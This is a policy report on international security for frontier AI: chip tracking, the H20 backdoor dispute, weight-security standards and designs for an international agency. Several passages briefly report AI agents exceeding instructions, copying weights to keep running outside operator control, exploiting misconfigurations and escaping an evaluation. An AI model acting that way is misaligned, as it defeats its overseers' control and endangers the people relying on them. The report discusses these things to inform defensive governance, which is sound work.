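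The chip industry has opposed the act on technical grounds. Its US association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The bill's supporters include three companies, named by Sputnik, that develop the tracking technology it would create a market for.

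Nvidia has since weakened the argument about feasibility. On 30 November it announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips to US export officials. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it estimates location partly from communication delay. Nvidia has not announced a starting date or, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out, a penalty for customers who refuse.

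### The dispute over the H20

China fears that if a chip can report to the United States, the United States might also be able to control it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors (hidden ways to access or control a chip) in the H20. Nvidia had designed the H20, a less powerful chip, for China to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and US experts' claims that tracking and remote shut-off were already mature technologies. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

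Nvidia denied the suspicion and argued against building in any such control, because criminals and hostile states could also find and use it. It has also said that its AI chips contain no tracking hardware, backdoors or kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. Fleet Intelligence is consistent with this denial, since it is software that customers install. TechSpot reports that the software cannot disable a chip or change how it behaves.

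For a location check, a chip only has to sign a number when asked, whereas a backdoor gives an outsider access or control. But a buyer can't easily confirm that a chip that supports the check has no backdoor. Nvidia has published the code of the Fleet Intelligence program that runs on the customer's machines, so customers can see what it sends. That code doesn't show whether a chip has hidden circuits, and Nvidia's own service still decides whether a chip passes.

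Nvidia originally presented the monitoring service as optional, but about a year later it made the tool compulsory for some foreign customers, for use in US government audits. This change is not evidence of a backdoor in the H20, but it will not have reassured China, and it gives China a reasonable objection to any international scheme in which one US company verifies everyone's chips.

### Hardware that both sides could inspect

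Publishing the full design of a leading AI chip is unrealistic, because the design is among its maker's most valuable secrets. Publishing the design of a small security processor mounted beside the chip is more promising. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version of this processor in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. It could answer location checks and limit which other chips the AI chip connects to. Its design would be simple enough for both governments to publish and study, and factories with older equipment could make it, which would widen the choice of manufacturers.

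A factory may not follow the published design, so each side would pick finished processors at random, take them apart and compare them with the drawings. If someone had altered 1 per cent of a large batch, a sample of 300 would include at least one altered processor about 95 times in 100. Destroying 300 small processors might cost a few thousand dollars, while destroying 300 AI chips at, say, $30,000 each would cost $9 million. A saboteur who altered only ten processors in 100,000 would probably escape detection, so inspectors should also shuffle the rest before delivery to stop anyone from sending an altered one to a particular site.

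The two sides could go further and fit two processors, one made by each side, so that a location check passes only if both processors sign it. Neither side could then fake a location using only a flaw hidden in its own processor. Several states would also have to run the checking servers and keep copies of the register, so that no single company or government could declare a chip missing.

In one version that Scher and Thiergart describe, an enclosure destroys the chip if it detects tampering. China would see this as a kill switch, and a false alarm could halt a training run. Erasing only the processor's key would be easier to accept. The chip would keep working but fail its next location check, and inspectors could then investigate.

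Such a processor might settle the argument about location, but not the one about the H20, because it cannot show what is inside the main chip. To check that, engineers from both sides would have to examine the design at the manufacturer's premises under strict secrecy, then compare it with finished chips. Even a long review might miss a few altered circuits among billions. Keeping the chips on an isolated network would stop a hidden function from receiving commands, but it would not stop a function set to act on a certain date. Chinese-designed chips would need the same examination, since US buyers and inspectors would have the same doubts about them.

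AI chips are easier to count because only a few companies make them, so inspectors need to watch only a few factories. But this also makes the chips harder to trust, since a buyer who distrusts one supplier may have no other, and the supplier's government can use exports to put pressure on other countries. A supplier with so few competitors has little commercial reason to open its designs, so its government would probably have to require it. That government would also have to accept foreign inspectors in factories whose methods it guards closely.

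Inspectors can count chips by hand without any of this hardware, provided the host lets them in. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately by visiting declared data centres, recording the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed.

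## Writing one security standard for many states

Inspectors can count chips against a register with little dispute about what to look for. To judge whether a site adequately protects its model weights, they need a standard that the states involved have agreed on. Several governments have begun to write such standards, but only for their own developers and officials.

### An American catalogue adapted to AI

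The longest list of requirements is for Security Level 3 (SL3), the middle of the security scale, which is meant to stop organised criminals and insiders. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) proposes 262 controls, or individual security requirements, for this level. RAND adapted them from SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The controls address 31 attack routes that RAND rated highly feasible, and a developer should be able to introduce them step by step within six to 12 months.

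The list has a different purpose from RAND's earlier work. RAND (2024) presented the benchmarks for its five levels as guidelines and said they were not meant as requirements or as part of a compliance regime. A government can put a numbered list of controls into a law or contract much more easily than a description of a level.

The SL5 draft adapts the same NIST catalogue to AI. For example, control IA-3 requires organisations to identify and authenticate devices before they connect, but leaves the devices to be specified. Thiergart and colleagues specify the AI chips inside a weight enclave and apply the rule to every kind of connection. They add that each chip must prove its identity with a key built into the hardware, and that chips must check one another before exchanging data, without relying on the computers that host them. These measures would stop someone from adding an unauthorised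 chip to a training cluster.

The draft has only 43 controls, about a sixth as many as RAND's list, although SL5 is a far higher level. It is short because it includes only measures that take years to prepare. Developers would take the rest from existing US rules, mainly those for secret defence data. NIST (2026), which is writing AI additions to the catalogue, likewise assumes that an organisation already has the catalogue's standard set of moderate-impact controls. A foreign developer that adopted only the new AI controls would therefore lack most of the protection those controls depend on.

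The draft also leaves developers to set some of the values. The catalogue requires regular tests of whether data can be smuggled out, but neither document specifies how often, and the draft gives no figure for the cap on outbound data. One developer could test every week and allow 1 megabit a second, another could test every two years and allow 100 megabits a second, and both could claim to comply. An international standard would need at least a minimum requirement for each value, or states that signed the same text could have very different duties.

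### What the law requires now

None of the main laws that apply to frontier developers requires a particular level on RAND's scale.

| Rules | Who must comply | Attacker to withstand | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | None named | The European Commission's AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | Each company decides, but must include insiders and outsiders other than states | The AI Office |
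| California's SB 53 | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | None named | Nobody in advance; the state's attorney general can sue |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely the same companies | None named | An office in the state's financial regulator |
| China's graded protection scheme | Operators of computer networks in China | Depends on the system's grade, from individuals to hostile states | Licensed assessors and the police |

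In the EU, *Article 55* of the AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The explanatory text in *Recital 115* extends this protection, where appropriate, to the model's entire life. One official might read "adequate" as SL2 and another as SL4.

The code of practice makes the word more specific. According to ASIS International, an association of security managers, the code covers cyberattacks, physical security and insiders, and aims to prevent theft, unauthorised release and unauthorised access. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing is voluntary and that companies can show compliance in other ways. But since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to a model or order its recall.

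Each signatory to the code sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to withstand, taking into account its models' current and expected capabilities. A company that thought states had little interest in its models could aim to withstand only criminals and insiders. The code also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. A company and a regulator may disagree about whether a model is "less capable" if it is worse in general but better at cyberattack.

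The AI Act applies to models on the EU market and excludes AI used only for military or national security purposes. Models that a company keeps for its own research may also fall outside the Act, although the SL5 draft treats such models as the main case. An international standard would have to cover companies' internal models and state bodies' models, or the most dangerous weights could be the least regulated.

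California's law requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law is broader here than RAND's scale because it covers modification, which is a form of sabotage. But each company decides what to promise in its framework, and the state can only hold it to those promises.

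These promises are often too vague to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent. The median was 18 per cent and the lowest score was 8 per cent. Many commitments used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", so an outsider could not tell whether the company had kept them. The paper also found it legally unclear what would count as a violation under SB 53.

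The scores cover all risk management, not just security, and measure what companies wrote rather than what they do. One would also expect a young industry to score below aviation. Still, a company that can be fined for breaking its own promises has good reason to promise little. A framework that combined the best practices found among the 12 companies would have scored 54 per cent, so a common text could be stricter without requiring measures that nobody has tried.

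New York amended the RAISE Act to follow California's approach, so complying with both states' laws will probably require little more weight security than complying with one. A developer can also cover the EU and California with one document. METR (2025) drafted a sample framework that marks which passages come from the EU code and which from SB 53. Using a single document makes compliance cheaper, but it combines duties to describe security without setting a shared level of security.

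China's rules for public AI services mainly cover content and training data, while model weights fall largely under its general network security rules. Operators grade their systems from 1 to 5 by how much harm would result if the systems were damaged. A licensed assessor must test systems graded 3 or higher at least once a year, under police supervision. Under the technical standard, grade 1 systems should withstand individuals with few resources, grade 2 small groups, grade 3 organised groups with considerable resources, and grade 4 hostile state-level organisations.

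This ladder closely resembles RAND's SL1 to SL4, so American and Chinese negotiators could start from a scale that both sides already know. The measures at matching grades may not be equally strong, though. The Chinese grade also depends on harm to Chinese citizens, public order and national security, so a model whose theft would mainly endanger people abroad could receive a lower grade than foreign governments would want.

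### The guidelines of 2023 and their successors

In November 2023, the British and American cybersecurity agencies published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, the first AI security guidance that many states shared. Agencies from 18 countries supported it, including Chile, Nigeria, Singapore and South Korea but not China. It gives advice on designing, developing, deploying and operating AI systems, and warns that attackers may steal a model's weights or copy its abilities by querying it. The guidance is voluntary, sets no security levels and includes no way to check whether developers follow it.

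Later texts were more specific, but fewer states issued them. In April 2024, agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advised organisations to keep model weights in a separate, tightly restricted area and to harden the interfaces that give access to them. These five countries have shared intelligence for decades. In 2025, the European standards body ETSI turned a British code for AI security into a technical specification with 13 principles. It too is a baseline for ordinary AI systems rather than a defence against attacks by states.

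The newest guidance comes only from US agencies. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents in which an AI agent exceeds its instructions. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies name copying model weights as one way an agent might keep running outside its operator's control. They advise developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. An international standard could adopt that assumption without much difficulty, since it gives no country an advantage.

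Twenty-two leaders, including those of Canada, Germany and Singapore, signed a call in September 2026 for common standards and for states to explore an international institution that could verify them. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, did not sign. It adds that nobody has settled whether one state would recognise an evaluation carried out in another.

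### Clearances, secure rooms and ciphers

A government that wanted to adopt the SL5 draft would find parts that only the United States can supply. The draft's rules for rooms and vetting follow US government models. Thiergart and colleagues have replaced some American elements so that private companies can use the text. For example, the draft uses a company's own clearance instead of a government one, and "SL5-protected information" instead of classified information. But they suggest that an NSA-certified type of encryption device may be preferable to the commercial one they require, and that a US programme of trusted chip factories could be useful. Only the US government and its contractors have access to either.

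Security clearances are especially hard to replace. A state normally clears its own citizens, using police, tax and intelligence records that it won't show to anyone else. Rules based on nationality also cause trouble when a company has staff or customers from many countries. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. According to Biometric Update, the company could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone for 18 days.

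An international standard could specify what every vetting process must examine (such as finances and foreign contacts), how often the host state must repeat it, and who must sign the result. This would make vetting requirements comparable across states. But a foreign government would still know only that the host state trusts the person, which would do little to reassure a government that distrusts the host.

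Encryption raises similar problems. US government systems must use cryptographic modules that have passed tests under FIPS 140-3, a US standard, and the SL5 draft applies that standard to devices that protect traffic between sites. China requires important networks to use commercial cryptography approved under its own law, which includes the SM4 cipher. SM4 always uses a 128-bit key, but US rules for secret data require a 256-bit key. A Chinese site that obeyed Chinese law could therefore fail a US test even if nobody knew of a practical attack on SM4.

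Governments have reasons for insisting on their own ciphers. NIST withdrew a random number generator from its standards after reports in 2013 that the NSA had built a weakness into it. A state that used foreign cryptography to protect its most valuable model would have to trust that the cryptography had no such weakness.

A common standard could specify how strong protection must be and let each state list approved ways of achieving it. International standards already include both SM4 and AES, the cipher that US agencies use, and FIPS 140-3 adopts an international standard for testing cryptographic modules. A site and an international agency could encrypt the traffic between them with two devices in series, as in the SL5 draft, using separate keys for each device. Each side could approve one of the devices.

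### Listing measures or naming the attacker

A standard can list the security measures a developer must take, or it can specify the attacker that the site must withstand and leave the choice of measures to the developer. If it lists measures, an inspector can check many of them directly. For example, the US rules that the SL5 draft draws on require guards to respond to an alarm within five minutes if secret material lies open in the room, and within 15 minutes if it is locked away. An inspector can test this by setting off the alarm and timing the guards.

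But a company can follow such a list without becoming secure. A catalogue of AI controls from RAND includes the instruction "Encrypt model weights and restrict access to authorized personnel only." A company could comply and still authorise a thousand people, or store the key beside the encrypted file. Similarly, guards who arrive in five minutes are too late if a thief needs only three minutes. Staff also tend to work on whatever the inspector will count, and a long list gives the inspector many items to count.

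A standard that names the attacker to be stopped keeps attention on the purpose of the measures, since a defence that is enough against one attacker can be nearly useless against another. RAND estimated that an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine learning software, while the most capable states would have more than an 80 per cent chance. Such a standard also lets the developer choose measures that suit its buildings and software. But compliance is hard to prove, because a company can declare that its site would withstand a leading intelligence service and nobody can show otherwise until a theft comes to light.

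Hired attackers can test the claim at the lower levels. RAND's OC3 attacker has a budget of up to $1 million, so a government could pay a team that much to try to reach the weights. But a site that such a team could break into 45 per cent of the time would still withstand five independent attempts about one time in 20. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of a break-in is below 5 per cent would take 59 failed attempts and cost $59 million. At OC4 the same test would cost $590 million, and the hired team would still lack the tools and access that a state builds up over many years.

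The best choice is therefore probably a mixture that changes with the security level. Up to SL3, the standard can name the attacker, list measures that usually stop it and give substantial weight to attack tests. The EU code partly takes this approach, because a signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. At SL4 and SL5, where nobody can stage a realistic test, the standard should rely more on measures with a physical effect that an inspector can measure, such as the cap on outbound data.

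### The limits of mutual recognition

Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, about 30 states already accept security certificates issued by other members for products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards, without repeating the examination. The Common Criteria is the international standard for evaluating these products. The manufacturer describes what its product protects and against which threats, and pays a licensed laboratory to examine it. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Only some members issue certificates, and they periodically review one another's certification bodies.

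The certificates have seven assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, which show how deeply the laboratory examined the product. Members originally recognised certificates up to EAL4. In 2014 they lowered the general limit to EAL2, and kept EAL4 only for product types for which they had jointly written detailed requirements. At EAL2 the laboratory tests the product against an attacker with what the standard calls "basic attack potential". A state that buys a foreign product with a higher certificate has to accept the certificate only up to the limit, and can demand its own examination for the rest.

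Recognition stops there partly because deeper examinations depend more on judgement. At the lower levels, evaluators mostly check documents and run known tests, so two competent laboratories should reach similar results. At the higher levels, evaluators must invent attacks, and a better laboratory will find flaws that another misses. Evaluators also need the detailed design and often the source code, which manufacturers and governments are reluctant to send abroad. Members may refuse to recognise a certificate if recognising it would conflict with their national security.

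These difficulties would be greater for AI sites. A certificate applies to one version of a product, whereas a data centre changes its software and staff every week. At SL4, a site has to withstand attacks by states, and the state reviewing another's certificate may be a likely attacker. A full evaluation report would show that state the site's weak points, but without the report it would have to take the certificate on trust. So mutual recognition might work for SL1 and SL2, and for SL3 among states that share test methods. At SL4 and SL5, governments would need either a small group that trusts its members or inspectors who answer to all sides.

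A group of European states recognize one another's certificates at higher levels for smart cards and similar devices. Smart cards are small and fairly uniform, and the laboratories, certifiers and manufacturers regularly compare the latest attacks and agree on how difficult each one is. This suggests states could certify some components of an AI site together even if they can't agree on a whole site. The device that enforces the outbound cap and the small security processor that answers location checks are good candidates, because each does one simple job and a developer can buy it as a finished product.

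A shared standard does not create this trust by itself. China has adopted the Common Criteria as a national standard but hasn't joined the arrangement, so France doesn't have to accept a Chinese laboratory's result, even if the laboratory examined the product by the same method as a French one.

### Keeping the standard up to date

A binding standard can fall behind the attackers it is meant to stop. In May 2026 NIST finished a new edition of its measures for protecting sensitive information held by contractors from state-level attackers. Mondaq's *Contractors Should Prepare As NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* reports that the new edition added 80 controls and withdrew 12. Yet the highest certificate for US defence contractors still requires 24 controls from the February 2021 edition, and the Pentagon must make new rules before it can require the newer controls.

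Voluntary guidance can appear much faster than binding rules. NIST, the NSA and CISA published their ten practices in October 2026, about three months after OpenAI's agents escaped from an evaluation. The agencies could move that quickly partly because nobody had to follow the practices. Binding rules involve some delay because companies that face penalties need time to comment and to comply.

The EU code refers to current practice rather than a list of measures that would go out of date. Signatories to the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) recognise that appropriate measures will often have to be at least the state of the art. However, a company and an inspector may disagree about what that requires at a given time. This wording also gives developers some influence over their own duties, since the state of the art depends partly on what they choose to do.

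A yearly review would not be fast enough by itself. If new attacks appear at random during the year, the next review would come six months later on average. Introducing the new defence could take another six to 12 months, the time RAND allows for its SL3 controls, so developers would have it in place 12 to 18 months after the attack appeared. Open-weight models trail closed ones in cyberattack by only about four to seven months, so an attack that at first only the most advanced AI could carry out might be available to anyone for half a year or more before the defence was in place.

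RAND's attacker classes also need updating as AI tools improve. If AI let the ten professionals of OC3 do the work of 100, a site that could stop them in 2024 might later fail to, even though neither the site nor the definition had changed. A certificate should therefore expire, perhaps after a year, and the developer should have to pass current tests to renew it.

States could make the standard easier to update by putting the parts that should rarely change, the levels and the duty to meet them, in a treaty. A technical annex would list the measures, and a committee could amend it without reopening the treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, a technical change recommended by the executive council takes effect unless a member objects within 90 days, in which case the full conference decides.

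Even this procedure can be slow when a change is politically sensitive. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in March 2018, members took until November 2019 to add that family of poisons to the convention's lists, and the change took effect in June 2020. A state that is using a method of attack has a strong reason to object to a measure that would stop it. The committee should therefore be able to adopt urgent, temporary measures by majority vote while the slower procedure continues.

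New attacks must also stay secret until developers have fixed the flaws they exploit. The European smart card group can discuss them in confidence because its members broadly trust one another. An agency whose members included rival states could not send them all a description of a working attack, because one might use it. It would have to inform the affected chip makers and developers first. Until those companies had fixed the flaw, it could tell governments only that a repair was urgent.

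## Deciding what an international agency would do

An international agency for AI security might only keep a shared standard up to date, or it might also train staff, warn developers about attackers, record incidents, certify sites, inspect them, or hold weights and chips itself. States would have to give up far more control to an agency that holds weights and chips than to one that only gives advice. How much control they are willing to give up determines how many people the agency needs and which governments could plausibly join.

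### Seven possible functions

| Function | What states give up | Staff | Access | What the agency must keep secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and training | Almost nothing | A few dozen specialists | By invitation | Weak points that advisers see |
| Setting standards | Some freedom to write their own rules | A small office and committees of national engineers | Test results and reports of new attacks | Attacks that developers cannot yet block |
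| Warning of threats | Some control over their intelligence | Analysts on duty day and night | Reports from states and companies | Sources and victims |
| Incident register | The option of hiding a breach | A few dozen analysts | Written reports and answers to questions | Technical details until the victim repairs the flaw |
| Certifying sites | The last word on whether a site is secure | About 40 assessors | Plans, staff rules and tests on site | Full assessment reports |
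| Inspecting sites | The right to turn visitors away | About 100 inspectors | Entry at short notice | Everything inspectors see beyond what they came to check |
| Custody of weights or chips | Sole control over them | About 500 guards and technicians | Permanent presence | Keys and guard routines |

The last three staff figures are rough illustrations. Belfield expects international governance to concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies, so the figures assume ten companies with five sites each, and that each employee can spend 25 weeks a year at sites. If five assessors spend four weeks at each site every year, the agency needs 40 assessors. If teams of six inspectors spend two weeks at each site four times a year, it needs 96 inspectors. Custody requires about ten employees per site if two must always be present, since a year has 8,760 hours and one person works about 1,700 of them.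 The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) covers the world's declared nuclear sites with fewer than 300 inspectors and about €150 million a year, so the cost need not rule out an AI inspectorate.

Advice would help most in countries whose authorities have never had to protect anything like a frontier model. A visiting team might find backups of the weights on an ordinary server, and the host could move them the next day. Advisers for SL4 and above are hard to find, because most people who understand the attack methods of leading intelligence services work for one or used to. Officers on loan from such a service would see the weak points of every site they visited, so the agency could have them teach general courses and send only its own staff to sites.

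AI companies already want better warnings. An open letter in August 2026 asked governments to improve how they share usable intelligence about threats, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A government could protect its sources by giving the agency only the technical traces of an attack, such as the address of a server the attackers use, without saying how it learned of them. The agency would then alert whoever was exposed. But if one member's spies were attacking another member's developer, alerting all members would reveal to the spies that they had been detected, so the agency would need authority to warn a victim privately. Even then, members would probably withhold their best intelligence about one another, so the agency's warnings would be more useful against criminals than against states.

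A register of incidents could reveal patterns that no single victim can see, such as the same supplier being involved in three thefts, but the register itself would be worth stealing. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that an apparent attack on Canadian government systems around the end of November 2026 affected some 125,000 documents in an online export control system. A register would also make honest countries look bad, since a state that reports 12 breaches seems less secure than one that reports none. To counter this, the agency could also publish the number of breaches that each state failed to report but others later uncovered.

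Customers, insurers and other governments will rely on a certificate more than on advice, so a wrong certificate is worse than none. The agency would also have to be careful about announcing a refusal, because thieves would learn which site is weak. It could allow a fixed time for repairs, perhaps 90 days, before publishing the result. Inspectors would check whether a site still matched its certificate.

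Custody makes more sense for chips than for weights. If a state agrees to take 10,000 chips out of use, the agency can lock them up and count them, but a state that hands over weights may have kept a copy. For weights, the agency could hold part of the decryption key, so that nobody could load the model without its consent. That would give it a veto over a company's most valuable product and perhaps over a military project. The nearest nuclear precedent is modest. Since 2019 the IAEA has owned a reserve of low-enriched uranium for states that cannot buy reactor fuel elsewhere, but the reserve is in Kazakhstan, which guards it.

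An agency that collects such secrets becomes a target itself. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence officers in The Hague. Their car, parked beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, contained equipment for breaking into wireless networks. Russia denied wrongdoing. An AI agency that kept the assessment reports for 50 sites in one building would have to protect that building at least as well as the best-protected site. It would be safer to keep each full report at the site it describes and only a short summary at headquarters.

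### What the nuclear agency does about theft

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, has compared the institution he wants for AI to the IAEA, according to Anews. Many others make the same comparison, which is easy to misunderstand because the IAEA does not send inspectors to stop thieves.

The inspectors' work is called safeguards. A country under comprehensive safeguards declares all its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration against what they count, weigh and sample, and also use seals and cameras. They try to detect, in time for others to react, whether the state itself has diverted enough material for a bomb. The IAEA sets that amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers do not have to accept these inspections and have volunteered only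 some of their sites.

Each state remains responsible for nuclear security, which means protecting the same material from thieves and saboteurs. The IAEA publishes recommendations, trains people and, on request, sends a team of foreign specialists to review a country's laws and sites. It has carried out more than 100 of these reviews since the mid-1990s. States are not required to request one. The team's report goes to the host government, which may keep it secret and does not have to follow it.

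Safeguards catch some thefts, because missing plutonium shows up in the accounts no matter who took it. An "IAEA for AI" that copied only the safeguards could detect stolen chips in the same way, by counting them, but not stolen model weights, because the owner still has the weights after a theft.

States have accepted some binding duties on nuclear security in the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. The original text, in force since 1987, mainly covered material in international transport. In July 2005 the parties adopted an amendment that extends the convention to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use and storage, and requires parties to make sabotage a crime. Each party must have suitable laws and a responsible authority. It must also apply 12 principles as far as is reasonable and practicable, including that protection should be based on a current assessment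 of the threat.

The amended convention also requires states to report certain events. After a theft, or a credible threat of one, a state must take appropriate steps to inform the IAEA and the states that seem to be affected as soon as possible. After an act of sabotage, it must inform the states it thinks radiation is likely to reach and, where appropriate, the IAEA. Parties must also report the laws they use to carry out the convention.

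The convention has large gaps. It does not cover material held for military purposes, which makes up most of the world's weapons-usable stock. A state may withhold information if its own law forbids disclosure or if disclosure would endanger its security. The convention provides for no inspections and no set penalty for a state that guards its sites badly. The amendment entered into force in May 2016, after taking almost 11 years to get enough ratifications. More than 130 states have joined it, but some parties to the original convention still have not.

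Reporting to the IAEA's database of lost, stolen and illegally traded nuclear material is voluntary. Its members have confirmed more than 4,300 incidents since 1993, but in a typical year only about 30 of the roughly 145 members report any. A voluntary AI register would probably be just as patchy.

A similar convention for AI could require states to name a responsible authority, punish theft and sabotage, and give prompt notice of a breach. But two gaps in the nuclear convention would do more harm in an AI convention. A thief can run a stolen model anywhere, so a theft concerns almost every state, and states should have to notify the agency instead of a few neighbours. An exemption for military projects could also remove the most capable models from the convention as soon as a defence ministry adopted them.

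Civil aviation is a more encouraging precedent. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) began auditing how well its member states protect airports and aircraft against hijackers and bombers. The programme covers every member, and auditors visit airports to see whether the rules work in practice. ICAO keeps the detailed findings confidential. States have therefore accepted compulsory security reviews before, though a foreign auditor would learn much less of military value from inspecting a baggage scanner than from inspecting a weight enclave.

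### The proposals and what they leave out

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization modelled partly on ICAO. The organisation would certify jurisdictions, meaning each state's system of regulation, instead of companies or projects. National regulators would deal with the developers, so foreign officials would have less opportunity to learn industrial secrets. States could also ask the organisation to monitor their companies for them, which would suit countries that cannot afford their own regulator.

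Certified states would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could stop selling those jurisdictions chips. Trager and colleagues suggest that each state might have to write these bans into its own law before the organisation certifies it. The penalties would then apply unless members acted together to avoid them, whereas penalties normally require joint action to impose. The chip ban is more practical than the import ban, which looks hard to apply now that so many goods are made using some AI.

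Trager and colleagues leave AI that a state builds under its own authority for military or intelligence purposes out of their proposal, because they expect slower progress there. They note that someone might copy proprietary systems and warn that states may try to use a monitoring body to gain access to developers' technology. But their scheme covers public safety in general, so it would protect model weights only if members included weight security in the minimum standards.

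Belfield's agency would inspect as well as certify. It would grow in stages out of the existing network of national AI safety institutes, beginning with joint tests of frontier models and ending with trial inspections of data centres. Like the IAEA, it would also promote research and share the benefits of the technology. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, states would sell advanced chips only to countries whose regulation the agency had certified.

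Belfield addresses both theft and sabotage, mainly through national rules that the agency would check. Developers would tell their government how they protect the weights from theft and the training process from interference, and would have to meet stricter requirements over time. Belfield accepts that the scheme would lose much of its appeal if frontier AI stopped depending on huge numbers of chips. The scheme would also have little influence over a state that can make enough good chips of its own.

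The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, published a far more restrictive treaty draft in 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. States would move all but small groups of AI chips into declared sites, where inspectors would monitor their use to catch forbidden training. Chips would be easier to guard at fewer sites, and a ban on larger models would leave less to steal in future, though existing models would still need protection. The draft also allows members, as a last resort, to disable hardware at a site that breaks the ban, so some sabotage would count as enforcement.

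In September 2026, 22 leaders signed a much less specific call, launched by Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the Finnish president's office, asks UN members only to "explore creating" an institution, which would also bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. It mentions AI systems that broke into real-world computer systems, but not people who steal weights or sabotage training runs. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, the call does not set up an agency, define the thresholds or make testing compulsory worldwide.

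Three weeks later, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made a more definite proposal. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, they want a body that sets containment standards for models capable of cyberattack and keeps a register of serious incidents. The register should eventually be public. Developers would at first run such models only on networks with no outside connection, under independent oversight.

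The scientists are worried about models escaping, but an isolated network also blocks remote attackers. Their standard would therefore protect weights from many thieves, although it would do little about a bribed technician or poisoned training data. The standard may also appeal to people who don't share the scientists' fears. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports that the letter attributes some recent incidents to "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Yann LeCun, an equally prominent researcher who did not sign, also attributes the incidents mainly to engineering failures.

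Canada wants a "technology stability board", modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. In September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the board would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Those evaluations would test how a model behaves rather than how well its owner guards it. On 3 December Solomon called the matter urgent but did not say whether anyone had agreed to set up the board.

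Nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. They committed to rapid alert systems. They also saw value in classifying incidents the same way and sharing information about serious ones, both cyber incidents and failures to control AI. A stolen model would presumably be a serious cyber incident. On a new body, the signatories agreed only that it was worth exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

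| Proposal | Main functions | Theft of weights | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Certifying states | Only if members add it to the standards | Only if members add it to the standards |
| Belfield | Certifying states, inspecting sites, controlling chip exports | Yes, through national rules | Partly, through protection of training |
| MIRI treaty draft | Inspecting sites, tracking chips | Indirectly | Permits some as enforcement |
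| Norwegian-Finnish call | Standards, verification, meetings of states | No mention | No mention |
| Scientists' letter | Containment standards, incident register | Indirectly, through isolation | Remote attacks only |
| Canadian board | Testing models before release | Not in its announced task | Not in its announced task |
| Paris declaration | Alerts and incident reports | Probably, as a cyber incident | Probably, as a cyber incident |

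Most of these plans would let a developer run a carefully tested model on a badly guarded server. An official who starts from any plan except Belfield's will have to add protections against theft and sabotage, and even Belfield's needs more detail on sabotage.

### Allies, rivals or everyone

The founders also have to choose the members. A club of allies could start with the five countries that already share intelligence and issue joint guidance on AI security. According to figures Gomes cites, a US-Chinese body would cover about nine-tenths of the computing performance of large AI chip clusters. A UN agency would be open to every state.

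| | Club of allies | US-Chinese body | UN agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers covered | Most, but none in China | Nearly all | All, if both leading states join |
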